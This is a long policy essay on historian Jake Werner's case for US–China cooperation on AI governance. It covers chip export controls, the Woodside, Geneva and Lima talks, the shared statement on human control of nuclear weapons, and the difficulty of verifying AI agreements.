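# Jake Werner's proposals for US–China cooperation on AI safety and governance

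## Jake Werner and his case for cooperating with China, to 2023

Jake Werner is a historian of modern China who directs the East Asia Program at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. He argues that the United States and China should manage the dangers of artificial intelligence together, through official talks, shared safety norms and limits on military uses. These proposals are based on a general theory of US–China relations, which he published in September 2023 in two papers that hardly mention AI.

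Werner earned a doctorate in history from the University of Chicago and held research fellowships in Taiwan, Shanghai and Boston, according to his Quincy Institute biography. He also co-founded Justice Is Global, a grassroots project that campaigns to reform the world economy, and Critical China Scholars, a network of academics. His work reflects this background, as he attributes the US–China rivalry mainly to the condition of the world economy and much less to weapons or ideology.

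The Quincy Institute, founded in 2019, takes a side in the debate over American power. When he introduced its panel discussion *Preventing Taiwan War* (2025), Werner called the institute "transpartisan" and said it aimed to turn US policy away from "global domination and militarism" and toward diplomacy. His own politics lean left. He addressed *A Program for Progressive China Policy* (2024) to American progressives, though according to a note in the paper, Quincy was also looking for a conservative version of the case.

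### Some terms of diplomacy

Governments discuss technology in track one dialogue, where officials speak for their states and can commit them. Scholars, former officials and company staff meet in track two talks, where they can try out ideas more freely because nothing they say binds anyone.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Xi Jinping in Beijing in June 2023. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser noted with concern that the readout, an official summary of the meeting, quoted Xi as saying that competition among major powers "does not conform to the trend of the times". In *Why Won't China Admit That It's Competing With the United States?*, Haenle and Wilder (2023) used her remark to open a discussion of why China's leaders reject the word "competition".

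US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They directly affect AI because developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run their models. NBC New York reported that the Biden administration defended its controls by citing concern that these technologies could help China modernise its military.

Verification is how one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same methods do not transfer easily to AI because a trained model is a set of files that a developer can copy and hide.

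### Competition and exclusion

Werner (2023), in *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* (Quincy Brief No. 45), begins by criticising Biden and his officials for saying they wanted competition without conflict and then calling every hostile measure "competition". Werner thinks this label hides the difference between competition and exclusion. Competition connects rivals in a shared space, such as a market, where the loser can try again. Exclusion is an attempt to push the rival out of that space. It may succeed against a weak rival or one that no longer cares to be there. Against a strong rival that wants to stay, Werner argues, exclusion is highly destabilising, and where it affects core interests it can turn manageable tensions into crises.

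He then asks why Coke and Pepsi compete without violence while the Sinaloa and Jalisco drug cartels kill each other's members. He thinks that saying Coke and Pepsi respect norms only restates the puzzle. His answer is that rivals need outside rules that limit the contest, and that those rules must serve a common good beyond the interests of either rival. He puts more weight on the common good because it gives each competitor a motive to obey the rules, since obeying them also helps it get what it wants. Each can also see that the other has the same motive, which gives both some ground for trust. Without that ground, each side is tempted to attack first and to see its attack as defence.

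According to Werner, the United States and China have had such a common good twice. From 1971 until the end of the Cold War, they shared the aim of containing the Soviet Union. From the early 1980s they also shared a commitment to market-led globalisation, and leaders in each country came to believe that their own success depended on the other's. The second arrangement decayed after the financial crisis of 2008, as growth slowed and Chinese companies began to compete directly with American ones. It was replaced by what Werner calls zero-sum pressure, a condition in which one country can gain only if another loses. He considers this pressure the main cause of the conflict, and the character of either government a lesser one.

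His view of export controls follows from this. By 2010 the Obama administration was looking for legal grounds to act against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Trump administration largely banned Huawei from the American market and restricted its purchases of chips and software. Huawei's smartphone sales then fell by about 80 per cent between 2020 and 2021. Biden kept most of Trump's restrictions and added companies to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to cut off firms' access to certain technologies. He also enlisted allies, and Japan and the Netherlands closed major gaps in the chip controls.

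Werner calls those chip controls a "blockade" and introduces them, in a list of eight exclusionary policies, with the words "perhaps most provocatively". He is troubled that they bar US persons from helping any Chinese company develop the technology, and that the limit does not loosen as the technology advances, which freezes China's capacity while everyone else moves on. He cites Alan Estevez, the official who drew up the controls, as having no objection to Chinese chips for car airbags, as long as China does not get the most advanced chips. Werner thinks the purpose was to hold China in "permanent subordination", though he does not accuse Biden of trying to wreck the Chinese economy.

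Werner argued that no Chinese government could accept this. The Communist Party bases its claim to rule on having ended foreign domination and brought development, and a coalition that includes former imperial powers was now obstructing China's development. The timing made this worse, because China's leaders were trying to deflate a huge property bubble and were counting on high-tech industry to replace property as a source of growth. Controls also tend to spread, because each one leaves gaps that officials then want to close. As evidence, Werner cited a June 2023 press report that Washington was weighing tighter limits on AI chips. The brief contains little else on artificial intelligence except a passage about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an investor in military AI.

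China had so far retaliated mildly, with export restrictions on two niche metals, a partial ban on the American chipmaker Micron, and some regulatory obstruction, such as withholding approval for an Intel merger. Werner expected later responses to be more combative.

Werner pays little attention to the military case for the controls. He reports the administration's claim that it had tailored them to national security, and answers that leaders in both countries regard advanced chips as a foundation of future growth. Both can be true, because the same chip can train a commercial chatbot or a targeting system. A rule aimed at the military will therefore also affect the economy, and Werner suggests no way of separating the two. He comes closer in a later policy note, where he complains that Washington used to impose restrictions only after exhausting the ways of mitigating a risk, and now imposes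 them without trying mitigation first (Werner 2026). By that standard, some controls could be justified if officials had tried milder measures first.

Soon after the briefs appeared, Werner said in a webinar that China "could accept a competitive framework but cannot accept an exclusionary framework", according to *Anti-China stance seen as harming relationship* (Zhu, 2023), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Xi's remark to Blinken is in tension with the first half of that claim. The remark doesn't refute it, since a government may accept an arrangement whose name it dislikes, but Werner was guessing at what Beijing would tolerate, and Beijing's public language suggested otherwise.

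### Common good diplomacy

Werner (2023) sets out the remedy in the companion paper, *Common Good Diplomacy* (Quincy Brief No. 46). He observes that the US and Chinese governments each accuse the other of tearing down the international order and claim to be defending it. He takes this as a sign that both are status quo powers, which want to keep the existing system and reform parts of it. China grew rich through open trade, still depends on it, and has not fought a war since 1979. Werner also faults China for its militarised conduct around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, forced assimilation in Xinjiang, the suppression of Hong Kong's democracy movement, and economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania.

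He argues that American leaders should therefore separate the diplomacy that frames the global system from everyday action within it, including business, military, political and cultural activity. In that diplomacy, they should treat China as a difficult but essential partner. Once a stable framework exists, the United States can compete within it as hard as it likes.

In diplomacy, Werner proposes judging each Chinese action by whether it raises or lowers zero-sum pressure. He finds examples of both in each of three areas: security, the world economy and climate. China's new coal plants and its drive to dominate advanced manufacturing raise the pressure, for instance, while its loans for infrastructure in poor countries and its cheap solar panels and electric cars lower it. He argues that the United States should resist the harmful actions and build on the useful ones, and complains that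 it now tries to counter them all.

Werner does not try to classify AI under this scheme in the brief, and it would be hard to do. Rules for testing dangerous models look like part of the system's framework, while the commercial race to build better models looks like ordinary competition within it. Military AI belongs to both, because the weapons are part of the competition and any limits on them are part of the framework.

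Four principles tell American diplomats how to proceed:

1. Include everyone. Talks on a new framework should involve at least the G20 countries and the African Union, since allies alone cannot make it legitimate.
2. Affirm China's constructive ideas, in public as well as in private, and coordinate American efforts with them.
3. Avoid polemics. Officials should criticise the results of Chinese policy and leave motives alone, and the United States should itself keep to the standards it demands.
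4. Negotiate over what remains. Werner accepts that Washington must apply pressure, but wants it to do so by inviting China into talks from which both sides can gain.

He ends with an agenda that begins with climate, where he wants faster emissions cuts at home, more joint research and a partnership to help poorer countries change their energy supply. He also wants Chinese and other development banks to finance more projects together. The two governments should write joint guidelines for economic statecraft, now that Washington has adopted Chinese-style industrial policy. They should also discuss reforming international institutions in a forum such as the G20 rather than the G7, which rich countries dominate. Werner's proposals for AI came later. This agenda does not include any, although ChatGPT had by then been public for more than nine months.

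### Would China reciprocate?

Werner considers the objection that China might refuse to cooperate even if an American government wanted to. He grants that pessimists have reasons for this view. Relations had been deteriorating rapidly for five years, and Beijing broke off negotiations after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

Werner first replies by citing Xi's own statements. On a video call in November 2021, Xi offered Biden cooperation in many fields, including energy, military contacts, and science and technology. In Bali a year later, after Washington had imposed the chip controls, he told Biden that peaceful coexistence was in both countries' interest. Werner took both statements from Chinese readouts, which show how Beijing wanted to appear. He concedes that "talk is cheap" and turns to past cooperation on the Paris climate accord, the 2014 campaign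 against Ebola in West Africa, and the 1979 science and technology agreement. China's leaders had their own interests in each case, as all governments do, but what matters to Werner is whether those interests fit within a larger common good.

The first two cases show that Beijing can do its part in joint work, but neither involved much of military value. A country that cuts its emissions gives its rival no weapon, and outsiders can estimate emissions from fuel use. Ebola threatened everyone, and fighting it exposed few secrets. But the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful to a military, and a government might gain a lot by secretly breaking an agreement. The Ebola precedent applies better to keeping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, which is a similar shared interest, than to limiting autonomous weapons.

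The science and technology agreement is the closest of the three, and its later history tested Werner's argument. The Biden administration had just extended it for six months when he wrote, and extended it for another six in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). The new text excludes critical and emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum computing, according to an agency report carried by LatestLY. In a Chinese state magazine, Lan (2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*) described the same exclusion and listed the remaining areas as climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality. Even this narrower agreement drew protests from some Republican lawmakers, who wanted to leave the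 decision to the incoming President Trump, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

So the precedent held for earthquakes and influenza but not for AI. This weakens Werner's case less than it first seems to. Beijing had publicly urged renewal, and the State Department advertised the new safeguards as protecting American security, so the episode is better evidence of reluctance in Washington than of bad faith in China. The exclusion also concerns developing technology together, and two governments can discuss how to keep AI systems under control without building any.

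### Beckley's case for containment

On 4 October 2023 Werner debated Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University and the American Enterprise Institute, in the Quincy Institute's *Is U.S.–China Conflict Inevitable?* (2023). Both men rejected the growing belief in Washington that recent diplomatic visits had done much to stabilise relations. Beckley had opened an article in *Foreign Affairs* that August by calling the hope that more talk and accommodation would bring peace an "old fairy tale", a passage reproduced in RealClearWorld's *Why America and China Will Be Enduring Rivals* (2023).

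Beckley's argument is partly historical. In a passage quoted by the John Locke Foundation, he counts at least a dozen great-power rivalries over two centuries and finds that diplomacy alone ended none of them. They lasted until one side could no longer compete, or until a shared enemy forced both to set their quarrel aside. Werner's own history gives this some support, since the common good in 1971 was opposition to a shared enemy. His second example, globalisation, helps his case more, but that cooperation lasted only while both countries were gaining from it.

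Beckley developed the rest of his argument in the US-China Perception Monitor's *Chinese Experts on 'Delusions of Détente'* (2023), an exchange with three Chinese scholars that appeared the week after the debate. He argued that the two countries saw each other clearly and had conflicting vital interests, so their rivalry was not a misunderstanding. They also faced what political scientists call a credible commitment problem. Any concession big enough to reassure the other side would leave the country that made it open to exploitation, so neither dared to go first. He thought there was little cooperation left to lose, because China had blocked an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, Xi had declared that no other country would set the timetable for China's emissions, and Beijing had recently turned down an American offer of military-to-military communications.

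One of the Chinese scholars, Shao Yuqun of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, brought up AI. She wrote that the two countries faced similar challenges from it and should lead global discussion of how to govern new technologies. She also wrote that containment would halt existing dialogue. Beckley answered that containment had not stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from working together to eradicate smallpox.

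The smallpox example complicates both Werner's argument and Beckley's. If rivals could cooperate against one narrow danger during a cold war, then talks on AI safety may be possible while the chip controls stay in place, and they do not require Werner's revived international order. By the same reasoning, Beckley's case for containment is not an argument against holding such talks.

His commitment problem is harder for Werner to answer, because AI makes it worse. Werner says in Brief No. 45 that clear rules and effective enforcement are desirable, but he ranks them below a shared common good, expecting each side to trust the other once it can see what the other stands to gain. That ordering is plausible for climate policy. But when one government can train a military AI system in secret, neither side would have much reason to trust an agreement without some way to check compliance, and Werner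 doesn't propose one in either brief.

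## Three official steps on AI: Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

In November 2023, two months after Werner published his briefs, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each time, the two governments published separate readouts that differed slightly.

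### Woodside, 15 November 2023

On the Saturday before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unidentified sources, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), specialists doubted the word "ban" because neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. An American official preparing the summit also told reporters he did not expect an agreement on AI.

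The nuclear half of the report was easier to believe. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, thought "even the craziest dictator" would probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons were a harder subject. China says it supports a ban on them, but its definition covers only weapons that no human oversees and nobody can switch off after launch, which leaves out most of what a military might want to build. Washington preferred voluntary norms. By then 45 other countries had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had not.

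Neither pledge appeared in either readout. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the talks between the governments are meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) says the presidents agreed to strengthen cooperation in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on counternarcotics. It gives no purpose for the AI talks and does not mention risk or safety. In the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi then sorted the summit's results by subject and put the AI talks under global governance, next to climate, rather than under military and security matters.

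So an American official could cite the Woodside meeting as a mandate to discuss dangerous AI systems, while a Chinese official could cite it to discuss almost anything about AI, including American restrictions on it. According to the Chinese readout, Xi had already told Biden that export controls and sanctions were stifling China's technological progress and depriving its people of their right to development.

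In the AI section of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), Matt Sheehan called the agreement "a modest deliverable" but thought Washington could build on it. He advised American officials to put off binding agreements and begin by learning how China regulates AI and exchanging good practices, because, he argued, each country's domestic rules shape how its companies build AI models more than a bilateral agreement would. He also warned that Chinese agencies were competing over AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the domestic regulations, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit that month, and the two had different concerns.

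Werner wrote regularly for The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, but its list of his articles includes nothing on Woodside, Geneva or Lima. His last piece there before Woodside, published on 1 November, praised California governor Gavin Newsom's visit to China. Its subheading called for "intelligent dialogue, not crude confrontation".

*The lost opportunity of the Biden-Xi meeting*, published in the Quincy Institute's own magazine, Responsible Statecraft, expresses disappointment with the summit. It passes over the AI talks and finds little in the other results beyond a willingness to keep talking. Its main complaint is that the presidents made no progress toward a shared framework for the relationship, which Werner's theory would also lead one to look for. But the article also blames Beijing for insisting that American actions cause all the problems.

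### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange. A senior White House official said they were meant to lay groundwork rather than secure major deals, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The official said the two sides disagreed on many AI topics, but that communication about critical risks could still make the world safer.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced talks on "artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety", while Beijing called the meeting an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two Woodside readouts had differed in the same way.

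Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the Entity List. The Chinese delegation included both of the agencies that Sheehan had named, the economic planning agency, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but its leader was a diplomat, Yang Tao, who heads the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither government named its defence ministry among the participants, so the delegations did not seem well suited to negotiating limits on military AI.

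In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans said that AI had to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" before countries could enjoy its benefits. They also said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. In the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), China asked for the United Nations to lead AI governance and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

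In its statement, the US government accused China of misusing AI, and the Chinese government protested about the restrictions in its own. Neither mentioned the other's complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported both complaints for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions, as observers had expected, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). In the Chinese account, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and they reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed in San Francisco. This account included the word "risk", unlike the one after Woodside. The reaffirmation settled very little, since the two governments had published different accounts of what their leaders agreed.

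The Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) describes Geneva as the "first meeting" of the dialogue, which implies that Beijing expected more. No second round seems to have followed under Biden. The Lima readouts, six months later, mention candid and constructive dialogue on AI but no further session, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later recalled only the one. The two governments did support each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, a small step toward shared safety norms, though such resolutions are not binding.

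An analysis from a Singapore institute, RSIS (2024), gives one reason to expect slow progress. Talks on AI cannot be completely separated from the rest of the US–China relationship, and China had already brought the wider dispute into them by protesting against restrictions.

Werner would probably agree. He did not single out Geneva, but *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, which he published eleven weeks later, repeated his earlier complaint about Biden's restrictions on China. In *A Progressive China Policy*, an interview with Wilson (2024) that autumn, he credited both governments with toning down their rhetoric and China with helping on fentanyl, but he saw "very little progress" on "more demanding forms of confidence building".

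He gave an example from each side. Washington wanted a system for managing military crises, but Beijing resisted because it suspected the Americans of wanting to provoke a crisis and escape the consequences. China had proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate a commitment never to use nuclear weapons first, and as far as Werner knew, Washington had not replied. He wanted "low-stakes discussion", a phrase that fits the Geneva talks well, to continue because "talking is better than not talking". But he thought the two countries would need something deeper to leave the path toward conflict.

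### Lima, 16 November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Peru, eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. There was little reason to expect a new commitment. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) said that initiatives begun under a lame-duck president "have little value". A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that months earlier China had refused to sign a document, from a conference in Seoul, ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches.

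The presidents nevertheless affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, is a little more explicit than the ministry's account and refers to human control "instead of AI".

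The rest of the two readouts differs. In the American one, the leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The ministry's English text omits this. It also omits the American wording about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving their safety, and keeps only international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

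Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Breaking Defense the previous year that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" uses of military technology because it considers the word politically charged. This may explain the missing line. If so, Beijing objected to the American wording and perhaps not to caution itself. Either way, the only commitment on military AI that both governments published is the one on nuclear weapons.

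In a January 2026 article, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan admits that the statement looks like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but says that it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

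Sullivan is defending his own work, and describing the negotiation as long makes the short sentence it produced look more valuable. But his account agrees with the rest of the record. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). If the negotiation lasted more than a year, it had begun by the Woodside summit, and the South China Morning Post's sources may have known of a real proposal that was not ready.

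### What the Lima statement leaves open

Sullivan told the same reporters that he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so by his account the two governments had renounced something neither was about to do. He defended the statement as a place to start, arguing that two nuclear powers that could agree on nothing in this area would face a long-term strategic risk.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. Satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, and analysts or software assess whether a signal is real. Planners choose targets, and advisers then give the leader a short list of options. AI could do much of this work without breaking the statement. For example, an AI warning system could mistake a harmless event for an attack, and a second system could recommend a counterstrike. A president who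 accepted the recommendation would have kept human control over the decision but might still start a nuclear war because of a software error.

The United States had already made a broader commitment with Britain and France, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover early warning and decision support, and "executing" would cover what happens after the order. Washington included this promise in the first version of its 2023 declaration on military AI but removed it because it could have kept other states from signing. The broader wording was therefore difficult even for countries much friendlier to the United States than China is. The narrow version may have been the most that Beijing would accept, though neither government has published the drafts.

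Neither readout defines human control. The term would seem to cover both a leader who has minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and one who can question the evidence for an hour.

The Lima statement also lacks any verification. Sullivan points out that even if inspectors could count algorithms as they count missiles, they would struggle to discover everything a given algorithm can do. Inspectors also have long experience telling nuclear power from nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model may serve both science and war. To prove it was complying with the statement, a government would probably have to show its rival how its nuclear command system works, which is among the last things any military would reveal.

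### Werner's verdict on Biden's diplomacy

Before Lima, Werner had mixed views of Biden. In *The China Challenge* (2024), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode recorded during the election campaign, he said the administration had "done a good job tamping down the rhetoric", but that pressures were building underneath a "semblance of diplomacy".

Werner was harsher by April 2025, when he wrote in *Could the US and China Conclude an Agreement* (Werner, 2025) that Biden's team had imagined it could avoid conflict by "conducting rudimentary diplomatic routines" while it steadily added to the pressures that lead to conflict. In his view, Biden's strategy centered on building alliances around excluding China and offering poorer countries concessions if they joined in. He thought the administration was so sure it was right that it had trouble seeing how this looked from Beijing. He does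 not mention the AI talks or the nuclear statement, so we can only infer that he would count them among the routines.

Others view this diplomacy more favourably. Chivvis (2026), who directs a programme on American statecraft at the Carnegie Endowment, covers the period from Woodside to Lima in a chapter called "Moves in the Right Direction". Chivvis describes Biden's officials as accepting that neither country could defeat the other without unbearable losses, and as aiming for "competitive coexistence", which means keeping American advantages while avoiding war. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) counted the nuclear agreement among the notable outcomes of Lima even though Biden was about to leave office. Sullivan claims the agreement proved that the two AI superpowers could manage risks together while competing hard.

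Part of this disagreement is about what diplomacy is for. If its purpose is to keep a rivalry from ending in war, the first meeting on AI and the first statement on AI and nuclear weapons are gains. Werner wants diplomacy to remove the causes of the rivalry, and by that standard the three meetings achieved almost nothing. They were never meant to loosen the chip controls, and Sullivan said in Lima that the Biden administration would urge Trump's team to keep those controls.

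The record partly supports Werner. Chinese officials protested American technology restrictions at all three meetings, and NHPR reported that Xi spent much of his opening statement in Lima on them. He plainly did not regard AI safety and export controls as separate. Werner had told Wilson that Beijing saw nothing to talk about because it believed the United States was determined to stop China from growing.

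But Beijing did talk, and between Woodside and Lima it agreed to a statement it had not accepted before, even though the controls were still in place. Exclusion therefore did not prevent a narrow agreement, though it may have prevented a broader one. Sullivan's account gives two other explanations for the slow pace: Russian opposition and a general Chinese distrust of American proposals. Werner could answer that exclusion feeds this distrust. That would be hard to test without seeing how Beijing negotiates on AI when Washington relaxes the controls, which Biden never did.

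## What Werner proposes for AI: dialogue, safety norms and military limits

Werner has said very little about AI directly. In his clearest statement, a single sentence quoted in the China Daily article *Quincy researcher* (Dang, 2025), he said it was very important for the United States and China to "work together to address some of the potential problems" with AI. Dang also paraphrases him as stressing the need for a global framework to reduce AI's threats to humanity and to employment.

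Most of Werner's AI agenda is inferred from his general agenda for US–China relations. In the interview, he supports cooperation between the two countries and some form of shared rules. He does not discuss military AI there, so the case for limits on it is based on his writing about nuclear weapons and military crises.

### From technology policy to AI

Werner was in Beijing on 24 March 2025 for a dialogue between the Carter Center, an American non-profit, and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a Chinese research institute. According to Dang, he also said that Chinese people have a right to seek economic growth through better technology, and that the United States should make more room for it. The paraphrases deserve less weight than the quotation, because a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing such views from an American, but they match what Werner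 had already written.

He set it out most fully in *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, which the Quincy Institute published in July 2024 with Justice Is Global and the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank. The paper came out after the Geneva talks but never mentions AI, though it does discuss the technologies AI depends on. Werner observes that both governments want to be largely self-sufficient in advanced computing, and that Chinese leaders see American technological supremacy as a danger to their national security. He accuses Washington of defending a "stranglehold on advanced technologies" while talking about workers. He warns that a government preparing for conflict will favour industries useful in war and neglect housing, health and education.

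One of Werner's remedies is to loosen intellectual property rules so that more people can use new technology to create wealth. He wrote the proposal for technology in general and makes no exception for dangerous kinds. It fits AI awkwardly because an AI model, unlike a battery design, may be able to help someone build a weapon, and wider access would spread that ability.

The paper describes the "real existential threats" to ordinary people in both countries as global, and discusses climate change and pandemics as examples. If Dang's paraphrase is accurate, Werner had added AI to these threats by the following March.

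His later texts hardly develop the point. *APEC Summit 2025* (Werner, Park and colleagues, 2025), a Quincy policy note published in October 2025 on the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea, mentions AI only once, where his colleague Karthik Sankaran quotes the host country's hope to "collaboratively unlock AI's potential". Werner's own part is about trade and leverage. His essay on the 2026 Beijing summit, *An Alternative View of What’s Next After the Trump-Xi Summit* (Werner, 2026), sets out a programme of global reform that includes no AI proposal.

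### A framework for survival and for jobs

An engineered pathogen or a model that escapes its developer's control could harm people in every country at once. Job losses are a different kind of problem because governments deal with them through national tax, welfare and labour law, and it isn't obvious why they would need a global framework.

Werner's economics suggests that if one country made its companies replace workers more slowly, companies elsewhere could undercut them, so each government would hesitate to go first. He makes a similar argument about wages. He wants a global system of labour rights as strong as the one that protects investors, partly so that low pay abroad no longer drags down pay in America.

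Werner may also have a political reason for putting employment next to human survival, since he believes that domestic insecurity produces conflict with other countries. In his account of the globalisation era, American politicians and executives who broke unions and moved jobs abroad escaped blame by playing on hostility to China. Large job losses from AI could feed the same resentment, even if American companies had built the software, though Werner doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

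Bilateral talks would contribute to the framework by giving other countries proposals to work on. Werner told Wilson that countries caught between the two powers should press both to cooperate. Washington and Beijing might therefore draft a common rule, for example on testing models for dangerous abilities, and then take it to a wider group that could change it.

Werner doesn't say which body should adopt the result. He usually prefers the G20, while at Geneva China asked for the United Nations. He also doesn't say whether agreement on safety should wait for agreement on jobs. It probably shouldn't, because he concedes that labour rights in China would require difficult negotiations, and a rule against helping terrorists make pathogens doesn't depend on those negotiations.

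### Government-to-government dialogue

Werner's most developed proposal is for regular official contact. In the Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), a panel discussion held in the week of the summit, he recalled a "very robust scaffold" of diplomatic contacts under George W. Bush and Obama. He said Trump dismantled it in his first term, Biden barely revived it, and Trump had neglected it since. Normal preparation for a summit would have included several rounds of lower-level meetings, a joint statement, and results for the leaders to announce, but he saw little sign of any of this.

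Applied to AI, this would mean a standing group of officials who meet whether or not a summit is coming and send agreed texts up to the presidents. The Geneva talks were supposed to start something similar. Werner asks Washington for the staff and the patience, and he asks Beijing to answer "core U.S. concerns that China just dismisses", as he put it to Wilson. Beijing would get the stability it wants, and Washington would get the kind of warning channel it has sought for military crises.

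In *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, Werner says that talks and other security measures of this sort won't remove the source of US–China tension, but they allow time for economic reforms that could.

The APEC note complicates Werner's theory of why governments negotiate. Common good diplomacy is supposed to work because both sides can see a shared benefit, but the note describes bargaining by leverage. Werner writes that Beijing spent five years preparing to use its position in mining, processing and manufacturing against Washington, and then forced Trump to back down from what amounted to a trade embargo. He thought Trump was more likely to make an agreement after recently using his own power and feeling the other side's. If AI negotiations also depend on leverage, a government that is far behind may have trouble getting the other one to negotiate at all.

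Werner does not say which agencies should lead, whether military officers should attend, or how often the group should meet. At the Quincy Institute panel, the moderator directed the AI questions to Werner's colleague Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy, who was more specific. Simon saw little chance of the two countries developing AI together and wanted talks on managing its uses and effects. He said unofficial "track two" talks were already under way and scientists in both countries would welcome moving them to a higher level. He also thought the United Nations, which Chinese participants favour, would be a poor starting point because Americans distrust it.

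Simon also argued that "race" was the wrong word for what the two countries were doing because AI, unlike a marathon, has no fixed finish line. In his view, the Americans concentrate on the most advanced models and the Chinese on putting AI to use quickly, so their efforts are partly complementary. That would make talks easier, but the difference is one of emphasis, since Chinese developers also build advanced models and American companies also want customers.

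### Shared safety norms

Dang's paraphrase mentions a framework but doesn't describe it. Werner hasn't said which models developers should test, what should stop a release, or whether companies should report accidents. His writing on other subjects gives a better idea of how he thinks countries come to share a norm.

On human rights, Werner wants the United States to hold itself, its companies and its allies to the standards it demands of China, rely on international law that China has already accepted, and take complaints to multilateral bodies. He lists "repressive surveillance" among the abuses this approach would cover, and much modern surveillance relies on AI. By this standard, the vague American complaint at Geneva about China's misuse of AI was a poor start. Werner would presumably have wanted Washington to name the practice it objected to and accept the same rule for its own agencies.

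Another method is to draw Chinese institutions into work that already has rules. Werner told Wilson that Chinese banks lending to poor countries should join projects financed by the World Bank or regional development banks, because they would then have to meet those lenders' higher labour and environmental standards. A joint AI testing project could similarly require both Chinese and American laboratories to accept a common test procedure in order to take part.

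Werner comes closest to proposing enforcement in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship* (Werner, 2026), a policy note on Chinese investment in the United States. He would admit Chinese factories in advanced industries if they met conditions such as sharing technology and buying from local suppliers, and he wants the government to monitor both American and Chinese companies closely to ensure they keep their commitments. This works because a Chinese company wants access to American customers, and American inspectors can visit its American factory. Neither advantage helps much with a model that a Chinese company trains in China for Chinese users. The US government would need the Chinese government to check compliance, or some technical means of verification, and Werner suggests neither.

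### Limits on military AI

None of these texts contains a proposal for military AI. Werner's discussion of weapons starts from the security dilemma, in which each side takes measures it considers defensive but the other sees as a threat. In *A Program for Progressive China Policy* he wants the two militaries to continue their talks on safety protocols and confidence building. He calls nuclear arms control talks "particularly fruitful", and wants Washington to answer China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty.

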